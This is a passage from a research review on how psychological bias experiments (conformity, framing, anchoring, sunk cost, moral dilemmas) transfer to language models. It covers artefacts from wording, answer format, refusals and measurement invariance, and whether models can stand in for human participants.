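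When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it had not simply misjudged the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also gave the models an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on the invented one, while gpt-oss-120B conformed 97% and 86% of the time, respectively.

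Bose suggests that Llama was recalling a specific experiment and that gpt-oss-120B had a more general tendency. But without the persona, more than half of gpt-oss-120B's conformity disappeared on invented content. A persona that values group harmony is close to an instruction to conform, which may be why the effect carried over so well.

In the framing test without the name, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option, whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. With the name, it took the sure option 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses. Adding the disagreeable persona reversed the effect, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. The same model could therefore appear to lack the framing effect, exaggerate it or reverse it, depending on two sentences unrelated to the decision.

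A model that knows which result to expect and has been told to be contrary might deliberately do the opposite, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Even when the prompt didn't name the experiment, the disagreeable persona reduced choices of the sure option to about half under both wordings, and the framing effect on the invented problem was −0.14.

The anchor had no effect on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, with or without the name or a persona. On invented quantities, the model nearly repeated the anchor. Bose notes that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem by attributing the same number to a random generator in one prompt and to a reliable source in another. A sensible reader would use the number only when it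 came from the reliable source.

The zero anchoring effect on known facts may also depend more on the model's confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, but may follow it when they are right and unsure. People anchor substantially on quantities they only partly know, but Bose did not test the model on quantities it only partly knew.

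The sunk cost effect did not exceed 0.02 in either direction in any of the twelve versions. However, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which makes the right choice rather obvious. Counting choices can also miss a weaker effect, like the one that appeared in Jev's probabilities but not in its choices.

In the group allocation task, the model refused to divide the points in 10% to 24% of trials without a persona, but in less than 5% with either persona. When it divided them in the named versions, it favoured its own group less than people do, though the uneven refusal rates make the averages hard to compare.

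Four of the five experiments ran only on gpt-oss-120B. Bose also tried two other experiments, which did not transfer to models in a usable form. The framing test had only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so the larger effect on invented content may be specific to that scenario. With the agreeable persona, the effect was no larger on the invented scenario (0.54) than on the textbook one (0.56).

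### Why would naming the experiment matter?

Naming the experiment may help the model recognise it and behave as participants are expected to. The name could also work as an instruction, since even a reader who has never heard of Asch can take the word "conformity" as a suggestion to conform. Or it may lead the model to recall the published result and reproduce it.

Simple recall does not explain the framing results well. The textbook problem produced no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the effect was larger on the invented problem, which had no published result to recall. But a model could have learned the general lesson that people gamble to avoid losses and applied it to a new story. Bose accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out.

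Bose proposes giving the model a wrong label. Suppose a prompt presents a framing problem but says that it belongs to a study of sunk costs. The explanations predict different results:

| What the name does | Expected result with the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Works as an instruction | No framing effect, because the label mentions only past spending |
| Makes the model look for the experiment it is in | A framing effect on both the textbook and invented problems |
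| Prompts recall of a published result | A framing effect on the textbook problem, if the model recognises it, but not on the invented one |

Bose has not yet run this test. Adding a label that says only "a psychology experiment" would help, since telling a model that it is being studied might by itself change its answers.

Prompts that don't name the experiment are a better guide to everyday behaviour, because people asking for advice rarely mention a framing experiment. With those prompts and no persona, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no conformity, framing or sunk cost effect.

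### Rewording and translation

Even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, researchers can word the same test in many ways. According to Bose's summary, Pagliaro (2026) tested eleven biases in eight models and compared the uncertainty due to chance with the uncertainty due to wording. For most biases, wording contributed more. Many effects were significant when the analysis counted each trial as a separate piece of evidence, but not when it counted each version of the prompt that way.

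Suppose four wordings of a test produce bias scores of +0.30, +0.25, −0.05 and −0.10. A researcher who used only the fourth wording would report a reversed bias, although the average score is +0.10. If each score compares 1,000 yes-or-no answers to the control prompt with 1,000 to the treatment prompt, that average is about nine standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence of an average effect across these four wordings. But for conclusions about wordings in general, there are only four data points, and their average is about one standard error above zero.

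Translation changes the whole prompt at once. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three problems to 169 people and three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. One problem asked whether the letter R, or its equivalent, is more often the first or the third letter of a word. The answer is third in all three languages, but people tend to say first because words that start with the letter come to mind more easily. Another problem adapted the logic puzzle about cards to an airport check-in desk, where an agent must decide which passengers to check when enforcing a rule about passports.

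The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Respondent | Letter: English | Letter: Hebrew | Letter: Russian | Check-in: English | Check-in: Hebrew | Check-in: Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 24 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 71 | 94 | 84 | 88 | 45 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72 | 72 | 43 | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o did best on the letter problem in Russian, but Russian was its worst language for the check-in problem and Claude's worst for the letter problem. These results don't suggest that any one language makes models more biased in general.

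The remaining problem, which asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, is harder to interpret. In the text collections that the researchers used, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, but "yes" is more common in Russian. A model that always chose "yes" would therefore seem badly biased in English and perfect in Russian. GPT-4o was right in 2 of 58 English trials, 49 of 53 Russian trials and 49 of 58 Hebrew trials. It was usually right in Hebrew, so it did not choose "yes" in every language, but the difference between English and Russian is not good evidence that its bias changed.

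Grander and colleagues used only one version of each problem per language, so a quirk of translation could explain a large difference. They also told the models, but not the people, to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles or psychological instruments. Bose's results suggest that this instruction could matter, because it hints that the question is a psychological test.

### Changing the answer format

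A model's answers can also change when only the answer format changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a 2024 study by Takemoto on whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the preferences they had measured in Llama 2 7B reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or declined to choose.

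If each kind of outcome appears equally often under both labels, a model that always chooses (B) should not appear to have a moral preference. But Oh and Demberg found that the original program distributed the outcomes unevenly. We can use their counts to work out what a model would appear to prefer if it ignored the dilemmas and always chose the same option.

| Apparent preference | Always the first option | Always the second option | People's preference |
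|---|---|---|---|
| Spares the larger group | 75% | 25% | Larger group |
| Spares humans rather than pets | 25% | 75% | Humans |
| Spares the young rather than the old | 24% | 76% | The young |

A model that always chose the first option would seem human-like about numbers but would reverse people's preferences about pets and age. If new labels made it always choose the second option, all three results would switch.

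Oh and Demberg then generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tested several models from 2023 and 2024. Two small OLMo models chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, so many of their apparent preferences fell close to zero. Some larger models kept clearer preferences, but Llama 3.1 70B still changed 20% of its valid answers when letters replaced the case labels, and it gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of dilemmas.

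The 12.6% figure makes the model look less consistent than it was. If each of the 15 alternative versions had an independent 20% chance of changing an answer, only 3.5% of answers would stay the same across all of them. One version also caused many of the changes by printing option B before option A, which is an unusual order. The model was most consistent about sparing humans over pets and saving more lives. When one option harmed people and the other harmed nobody, it chose correctly 99% of the time with case labels and 94% with letters. The model could do the task, and the format mattered most when the choice was less clear.

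Replacing a rating scale with two options can also change a model's judgments. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answer as survey respondents with assigned profiles. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of their ratings supported statements about issues such as abortion. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no", support fell to 60.7%. Support was also lower than on the scale when they had to choose between 1 and 0, regardless of which number meant support, so a bias against the word "yes" does not fully explain the drop.

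Lu and colleagues cite a study of households in Honduras in which people were 13% more likely to answer "yes" with two options than on a scale. The models shifted in the opposite direction, although they were asked different questions. They may have been too positive on the scale rather than too negative with two options, and for statements of opinion there is no correct answer to settle which.

A second experiment used news headlines that people had already rated. Compared with the human ratings, the models showed no consistent bias when they rated headlines on a scale, but they were too negative when they had to choose between two options. They judged 23% of headlines positive when asked whether a headline was positive, but 59% when asked whether it was negative, because they often answered "no" to both questions. Chatbots show the same kind of yes-no bias in moral dilemmas.

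### How a format preference can look like a reversed bias

Older research on survey questions provides a good worked example. People are less willing to say that something should be forbidden than to say that it should not be allowed, although the two mean much the same. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for this and other effects of survey wording. Their score was:

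score = % answering "no" to "allowed" − % answering "yes" to "forbidden"

A positive score follows the human direction. Three base versions of Llama 2 scored −60, −55 and −42, which look like strong reversals, but a tendency to pick option A could also produce negative scores. In the examples that Tjuatja and colleagues print, "yes" is option A and "no" is option B for both questions, so opposition to the activity is option B in the control question and option A in the treatment question. A model that always picks A, regardless of the question, scores −100, and one that always picks B scores +100.

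Suppose a model picks A automatically in a share m of its answers. In the rest it considers the question, and it opposes the activity in a share p of those, whichever wording it reads. It has no wording bias, but its score is not zero:

opposition in the control question = (1 − m) × p

opposition in the treatment question = m + (1 − m) × p

score = −m

The model's opinion, p, cancels out and leaves only m, its preference for the letter A. Suppose one question asks whether people should be allowed to fly drones near homes, and a second asks whether they should be forbidden to. If m is 60% and p is 50%, the model opposes the drones in 20% of answers to the first question and 80% of answers to the second. Its score is −60, almost exactly the result for the smallest Llama model. This doesn't prove that the Llama models merely preferred A, but we can't rule it out from their scores. A preference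 for B could likewise explain some of the apparently human-like results.

Counterbalancing means repeating both questions with the options in the other order. Here is the same imaginary model:

| Options | Opposes when asked about "allowed" | Opposes when asked about "forbidden" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is yes, B is no | 20% | 80% | −60 |
| A is no, B is yes | 80% | 20% | +60 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

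The two scores average zero, which shows no wording bias, and half the gap between them gives the 60-point preference for A. If the model had a real reversed bias and no letter preference, its score would be negative in both orders. Researchers should report both scores as well as the average, because a model that always picked A would also average zero, and the test would then show nothing about how it responds to the wording.

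A model's preference for certain answer letters can also distort other scores based on how often it picks a target option, including some of those used by Itzhak and colleagues. The preference cancels out only if the target has the same letter in both prompts. Similarly, if 7 on a rating scale means strong support in one prompt and strong opposition in the other, a model that favours high numbers will seem to switch from support to opposition.

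Swapping the order does not correct for every format preference. If the imaginary model favoured the word "yes" instead of the letter A, it would score −60 in both orders, as it would if it had a real reversed bias. Researchers can check for this by replacing "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels and swapping the labels' meanings in half of the trials, as Lu and colleagues did with the letters K and L.

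A test can distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position only if some prompts print B first. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of dilemmas when Oh and Demberg swapped the case labels but left the two outcomes in place, and in 78% when they swapped the outcomes but left the labels in place. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label, but a preference for a position fits the two results better.

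Another useful check is to make a change that should not affect the answers. Tjuatja and colleagues added typing errors and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found did not affect people's answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading question raised agreement by 5.5 points, the same direction as in humans, but one kind of scrambling moved answers by 28.7 points the other way. Because the model was far more sensitive to spelling, the first result alone could misleadingly suggest that it was human-like. All nine models responded significantly to at least some of these errors, so a shift after a change of wording is not enough to show a specific human bias or its reversal.

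Some reversals reported elsewhere are more robust. Jev's reversed framing effect on the edited disease problem appeared whichever answer came first. In the status quo test by Malberg and colleagues, a model that always picked the same letter would score zero, so a letter preference could have hidden some of the models' preference for change but not created it.

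## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a model?

A shift that persists when the labels and order of the options change may still not be a reversed bias, because a test designed for people may work differently on a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

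### What must hold for a test to transfer

The formal requirement is measurement invariance. Two test-takers with the same amount of a trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to a single test item as:

answer = α + λ × ξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, α is the answer's baseline regardless of the trait, and ε is noise. On a questionnaire, a model's α can make its scores look human. People's average scores on one five-point personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66. If the test scores half of its items in reverse, a model that always ticks 5 gets 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the human range.

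Bias experiments are less exposed to this mistake because they compare two prompts. If the average control answer is α and the average treatment answer is α + λ × ξ, subtraction removes α. But it cannot separate λ from ξ, so a score of zero may mean that the model has no bias (ξ = 0) or that the test does not detect the bias it has (λ = 0). Subtraction also assumes that nothing else differs between the two sets of answers, which is false if the model recognises the experiment, if its answers are already at the limit of the scale, or if it refuses one prompt more often than the other.

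### Knowing the experiment

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from cognitive science and compared their answers with people's. They also asked models to name the paper an experiment came from, without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Gemini's answers were not significantly more human-like when its guess was closer to the right title (r = 0.108, p = .184). In a separate test described in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the original.

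This is reassuring about ordinary papers but less so about the disease problem, because a model needs only the direction of that effect to reproduce or avoid it.

An older study shows how familiarity might produce a reversal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2023 on classic reasoning problems. Four of the problems came in two versions, the original and one that people solve more often, usually because it explains the problem better. The models did better on the easier version of only one problem, and generally did better on the original wording of the other three. One of those three was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show. GPT-4 named the problem in nine of ten runs with the original wording and in none with the easier one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest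 that the originals were in the models' training data. If so, the clearer wording hurt performance by making famous puzzles harder to recognise.

Rewording a test does not always solve this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes memory of exact wording, which paraphrasing gets around, from memory spread more widely, which only new material can expose. Knowledge of the framing effect is probably spread more widely, so replacing the disease in the problem with a flood may not be enough to rule out memory.

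### A population of one

The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose tested for it by having a model state a preference many times and estimate the percentage of others who would agree. Compared with the model's own repeated answers, the estimates were too low in every version of the test, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. This isn't clear evidence of a reversal, because a model agrees with itself much more than people agree with each other.

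In an invented example, 60 of 100 people choose option A and estimate that 65% of others agree, while the other 40 choose option B and estimate that 50% agree. A model answers 100 times and gives the same estimates, but chooses A 80 times.

| Who answers | Compared with | Error when choosing A | Error when choosing B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | The same 100 people | 65 − 60 = +5 | 50 − 40 = +10 | +7 |
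| One model, 100 times | Its own answers | 65 − 80 = −15 | 50 − 20 = +30 | −6 |
| One model, 100 times | The 100 people | 65 − 60 = +5 | 50 − 40 = +10 | +6 |

The model's estimates are the same in the last two rows, and the sign changes only because the comparison does. With these estimates, the effect reverses if the model chooses A at least 74 times. If it chose A every time, the true share would be 100% and no estimate could be too high, so the test could not detect false consensus. Bose treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. The prompt should also say who the "others" are, since the word could reasonably mean people.

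Any measure that depends on how much the test-takers differ has this problem, including the effect sizes for GPT-4o's essays about Putin. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers were so alike that, to compare the spread of opinion, they asked each model to state what share of people would choose each option. Sühr and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a population, and the answer affects how we read even a simple result. Ten different solutions to a puzzle show disagreement if they come from ten people, but inconsistency if they come from one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi read their models' varying answers as inconsistency.

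### Answers with no room to move

People are more likely to agree to a big request from someone who has just done them a favour. In Bose's version, a scripted character made such a request of the model, sometimes after doing it a favour. With the agreeable persona, the model agreed 100% of the time, and with the disagreeable persona, about 0% of the time. The favour had no effect with either persona, but this doesn't show that the model ignores favours, because each persona was strong enough to settle the answer on its own.

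Without a persona, the direction of the effect depended on the version of the test. In the textbook version, which named the experiment, compliance was 1.23 times as high after a favour as without one. In the invented version, which didn't name it, compliance was 0.77 times as high, and a researcher who ran only that version would have reported a reversal.

The same problem may explain why Bose found a framing effect of only 2 points when the prompt did not name the experiment. In that test, gpt-oss-120B was already taking the sure option nearly every time. Suppose that loss wording triples the odds of gambling. A model that gambles half the time under gain wording would go up to 75%, but one that gambles 1% of the time would go up to only 3%. A gap of 2 points could therefore come from a fairly strong effect on a model that almost never gambles, or from a couple of stray answers. Researchers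 could tell which by making the gamble more attractive until the model takes it about half the time, and then changing the wording.

### Missing answers

Refusals can distort a comparison even when every recorded answer is accurate. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between its own group and a rival one. With the textbook groups and the experiment named, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, but only 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Bose measured favouritism as the gap between the two groups' points divided by the total, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to one's own group scores 1. Among the remaining answers, the averages were between 0.215 and 0.248 without a persona and with the agreeable one, and about 0.08 with the disagreeable one.

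Each average came from 160 trials, but the model refused 38 of the trials without a persona. The true average without a persona would be between 0.16 and 0.19 if the model would have split evenly in all 38, and between 0.40 and 0.43 if it would have given everything to its own group, so we can't tell whether the agreeable persona changed favouritism. The effect of the disagreeable persona is more certain, because its average could not exceed about 0.10 even if its three refused trials would have shown complete favouritism. The difference could disappear only if many of the refused trials would have favoured the other group.

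Bose's program at first counted these refusals as unreadable because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. Researchers who discard unreadable answers without looking at them could easily miss refusals in the same way.

### Errors that people do not make

When people get a classic bias problem wrong, they usually give the answer that the bias predicts. To check whether models do the same, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each one twelve problems ten times. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

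| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| Bard | 59.2 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.7 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |

Human-like errors made up at most 37% of any model's wrong answers. A test that counted only those errors would rank Llama 2 70B as the least biased model, although it was right least often. It avoided the human error partly by not answering. For example, it refused one problem about a woman's job and her activism, saying the question contained harmful stereotypes.

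These models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such problems. A newer problem is that two tests of the same bias can disagree. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had six models answer as simulated copies of real survey participants. The sunk cost effect reversed in five of them, including gpt-oss-120B, which had shown no such effect in Bose's tests. The study also tested omission bias with a vaccine problem, in which people show the bias by refusing the vaccine. About 45% of people typically refuse it, but the five models with reported figures refused 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, had found a stronger omission bias in chatbots than in people.

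The studies used different models and instructions, which may partly explain why their results conflict. But a model trained on a lot of advice in favour of vaccination could accept the vaccine whether or not it generally favours inaction. For such a model, "omission bias" may not describe a single tendency, and its score on one test would not predict its score on another.

Consistent scores also don't show that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found the scores moderately stable when they varied the items and prompts. But according to Sühr and colleagues, models' rankings on those tests did not match their rankings on practical tasks where the same attitudes should matter.

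### What if the causes differ?

Psychologists often explain human biases by emotion or by limits on attention, memory and time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that many apparent errors are compatible with a mind making good use of limited computing power.

The explanation is most detailed for anchoring. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), a person starts at the anchor and adjusts in steps, each of which takes time. The later steps improve the estimate less, so it can pay to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor. The original model uses random steps, but a simpler version shows the logic. Suppose the anchor is 100 units away from the estimate that the person would reach with unlimited time, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. After n steps:

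total cost = (cost per unit of error × 100 × 0.8ⁿ) + (cost per step × n)

| Cost per unit of error | Cost per step | Best number of steps | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 41 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | Approaches 0 |

In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people adjust less when taking longer is penalized more heavily, which increases the bias, and adjust more when errors are penalized more heavily, which reduces it.

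People may stop adjusting away from an anchor too early because they are bored or in a hurry, but neither applies to a language model. If a model did anchor because it stopped adjusting too early, longer reasoning should reduce the bias, and a warning that errors have serious consequences might too. Kraishan found no reliable reduction with longer reasoning, although the amount of reasoning in his models varied less than he had intended. A human-like anchoring score is therefore weak evidence that a model anchors for the same reason people do.

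Under this account, the remaining gap shrinks towards zero when steps take no time or effort, but it never becomes negative. Lacking the human limits could therefore explain why a model has no anchoring bias, but not why it moves away from the anchor. Bose suggests that sunk costs may have no effect on a model because it has nothing like pride or regret. That would likewise explain a score of zero, but not the reversed sunk cost effect in five models, which must have treated past spending as a reason to stop. They may have learned the advice not to throw good money after bad and applied it too broadly.

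*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that people and models can develop similar biases, even if they work differently, because both process information in sequence with limited access to what comes later. This is plausible for anchoring and other order effects, but it does not obviously apply to framing, where the same facts can come in the same order under both wordings. It also does not explain reversals, because the paper's formula predicts the size of a human effect by multiplying the model's effect by positive numbers, which always gives both effects the same direction.

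### Are less biased models better decision makers?

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question the effort to remove these biases from models. They argue that biases often help people reach good enough decisions, and that a model without them is not neutral, because somebody has to choose what replaces the bias. In one of their examples, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians if it stays on course and one if it turns, and neither favouring inaction nor favouring action is neutral.

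Framing is a good test of the second argument. Suppose a model takes the sure option 70% of the time under gain wording and 30% under loss wording. A developer could remove the bias by making the two figures match, without deciding which option is right. But the figures could match at 70%, 30% or anywhere else, and each rate would produce different advice. Dentella and colleagues are therefore right that removing a bias leaves a choice to make, but that doesn't mean the inconsistency was worth keeping.

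Their first argument depends more on the task. A doctor who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate may be hinting that the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording is using information. The wording carries no such information when an experimenter assigns it at random.

Other biases simply make people less accurate. Suppose a light is green 70% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to guess each colour in advance. Someone who always guesses green will be right 70% of the time. People often match the odds instead, guessing green 70% of the time and red 30%, which makes them right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In the digital twin study, every model chose the better strategy on a problem of this kind, compared with 30% of people.

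Dentella and colleagues' argument is weakest when they extend it to biases found only in models, including the tendency to answer "no". A chatbot that answers "no" to both a question and its opposite is not using a shortcut that works well in some other setting.

The claim in their title still holds, since Llama 2 70B made no human-like errors but usually gave a wrong answer or no answer. Accuracy and resemblance to people can even rise together. In the eleven CogGym experiments with accuracy scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched people's more closely when its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (r = .72).

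### The case for using human tests

In *Machine Psychology* (2023), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues defend using psychological experiments on models. Users encounter a model's behaviour, not its internal workings, and nobody can yet predict most of that behaviour from the workings. Experiments also suit the largest models and those whose developers keep the details secret. Psychologists have studied people and animals this way without first knowing what every neuron does. Terms such as "bias" can help explain a pattern even if no particular part of the brain or network corresponds to them.

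The researchers recommend doing more than copying the old tests. An experiment should state in advance how models with and without a certain tendency would behave, and include controls that rule out other explanations. The researchers also call for new wordings, varied sets of prompts, and answer options in every order. They warn that failing one test may not show that a model lacks an ability, just as a slip in arithmetic does not show that a person can't add.

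Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI instead, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would accept that a model's estimate fell after it read a high number. They would disagree about calling this a reversed anchoring bias before further tests. That name implies, for example, that the model will also move away from anchors in other tasks, and that this movement has something to do with how it forms estimates. Researchers can check these predictions, and the name becomes more useful each time one holds. Sun and colleagues checked for a predicted process behind models' human-like shopping choices and found it about as often as chance would produce.

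Some checks are also easier with models than with people, because researchers can change one word and retest the same model, or change the training data and see whether the bias changes too. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of a model's internal workings. This would help most where the scores look human, because very different processes can produce the same score.

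### Checks for a claimed reversal

No published reversal seems to have passed all of the following checks. Most are cheap compared with the cost of training a model.

1. Run scripted answers through the scoring program before using any real ones. Answers that follow the human bias should score above zero. Answers that are random, always choose the first option or ignore the manipulation should average zero. If a script that maximises the average payoff scores below zero, a negative score may only reflect arithmetic.
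2. Give people the same items. Wu and colleagues recruited 521 people to repeat 15 of their experiments, and the new averages matched the original human data better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (R² of 0.84 against 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match). If people no longer show the bias after a researcher adapts the test, there is nothing for a model to reverse.
3. Use many new scenarios and several wordings of each, and treat the scenario as the unit of evidence. In CogGym, the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic.
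4. Adjust the items until the control answers lie well inside the scale, so that the treatment can move them either way.
5. Report refusals and unreadable answers separately for each prompt, and recalculate the score under the worst assumptions about what is missing.
6. If the score depends on what others think or do, compare the answers with an outside group.
7. Vary the strength of the manipulation. If past spending really makes a model readier to quit, doubling the amount spent should not make it less ready.
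8. Repeat the finding with a second test of the same bias that shares neither the story nor the answer format. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the reason in a different case: a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, should not merely measure politeness. In the same way, a test of sunk costs should not merely measure whether a model has learned that managers ought to abandon failing projects.

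## Can models stand in for human participants, or correct human judgment?

A language model that stands in for survey participants needs to share people's biases, but one that gives advice is usually more useful without them. Reversed and exaggerated biases cause problems in both uses. A simulation may predict the opposite of what a change of wording does to people, and a model giving advice may strengthen the error it was supposed to correct.

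### Repeating 156 experiments with models

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as participants. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in 2025. All the experiments used written scenarios, which suit a model because the human participants also only had to imagine the situation.

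The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. They also did worse on race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, they tended to give ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms.

The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. The models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original experiment had found none. Li told Tsinghua University that people's minds wander, whereas repeated calls to one model give similar responses. On this view, some of the extra effects could be real ones that the human experiments were too noisy to detect.

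Human replications give reason to doubt this. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* tested 274 published claims on new data, and only 55.1% held up. If the experiments that Cui and colleagues chose were about as reliable, 45% of their effects would fail with new participants. The models would then have confirmed at least 40% of those failures, even if they also confirmed every sound result. (Scenario experiments may be more reliable than average, which would lower this figure.)

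*Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, reports pilot results comparing models with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated classic experiments on people. Giving each simulated participant a different personality and background made the answers more varied, and the models then agreed with the human replications in 37.5% of studies, compared with 7.7% without these profiles. Even with the profiles, agreement was only 14.3% for studies that had failed to replicate in people. The percentages imply very few studies, probably 6 matches out of 16 with profiles and 1 out of 13 without, but they do not suggest that models are good at recognising effects that people do not show.

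Li suggests using models for trial runs before testing people. Inflated effects make this risky, because researchers often use a trial run to decide how many people to recruit. If the true correlation is 0.25, a study needs about 124 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a model makes the effect look two and a half times as large, the same calculation gives 23 people, and a study of that size would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the true correlation.

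### The right average and the wrong effect

A simulation can match people's average answer and still be wrong about what changes it. For example, a hospital might want to know whether patients are more likely to accept an operation if it tells them the survival rate or the death rate. A simulation could correctly predict how many patients accept on average but be wrong about the effect of the wording.

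| Who answers | Accept, survival rate (%) | Accept, death rate (%) | Average (%) | Effect of wording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 50 | 60 | +20 |
| Exaggerating model | 95 | 25 | 60 | +70 |
| Unbiased model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Reversing model | 50 | 70 | 60 | −20 |

If the hospital checked only the overall acceptance rate, all three models would look perfect. The exaggerating model would correctly predict which wording leads more patients to accept, but the hospital would prepare for far too many operations. The unbiased model would predict that the wording makes no difference. The reversing model would predict an effect in the wrong direction, and simulating more patients would make the hospital more confident in the mistake.

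Gao, Burtch and colleagues tested whether models respond to changes in a game as people do (*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, 2024, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). In the game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17. Most of the eight models, from 2023 and 2024, asked for 19 or 20.

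In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive, and people respond by choosing 19 more often, a step back towards simpler reasoning. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. Like people, Claude 3 Sonnet moved towards 19, but its reasoning became deeper because it lowered its requests, whereas people raised theirs. A researcher who looked only for more choices of 19 would have counted this as a match with human behaviour.

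Giving the models demographic profiles did not make their answers more human-like. Giving GPT-4 the original paper on the game helped, but its answers still differed significantly from people's. Only GPT-4o matched them, after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the answers from that paper. This match doesn't show that it could predict a new experiment. The models could usually recite the rules of an older game that tests the same kind of reasoning, but almost never the rules of this one, so their earlier success on the older game may have come partly from memory.

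### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

A model trained to imitate experimental participants might do better than an ordinary chatbot, which is not built for that. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur was also a comparison model in the study of moral dilemmas.

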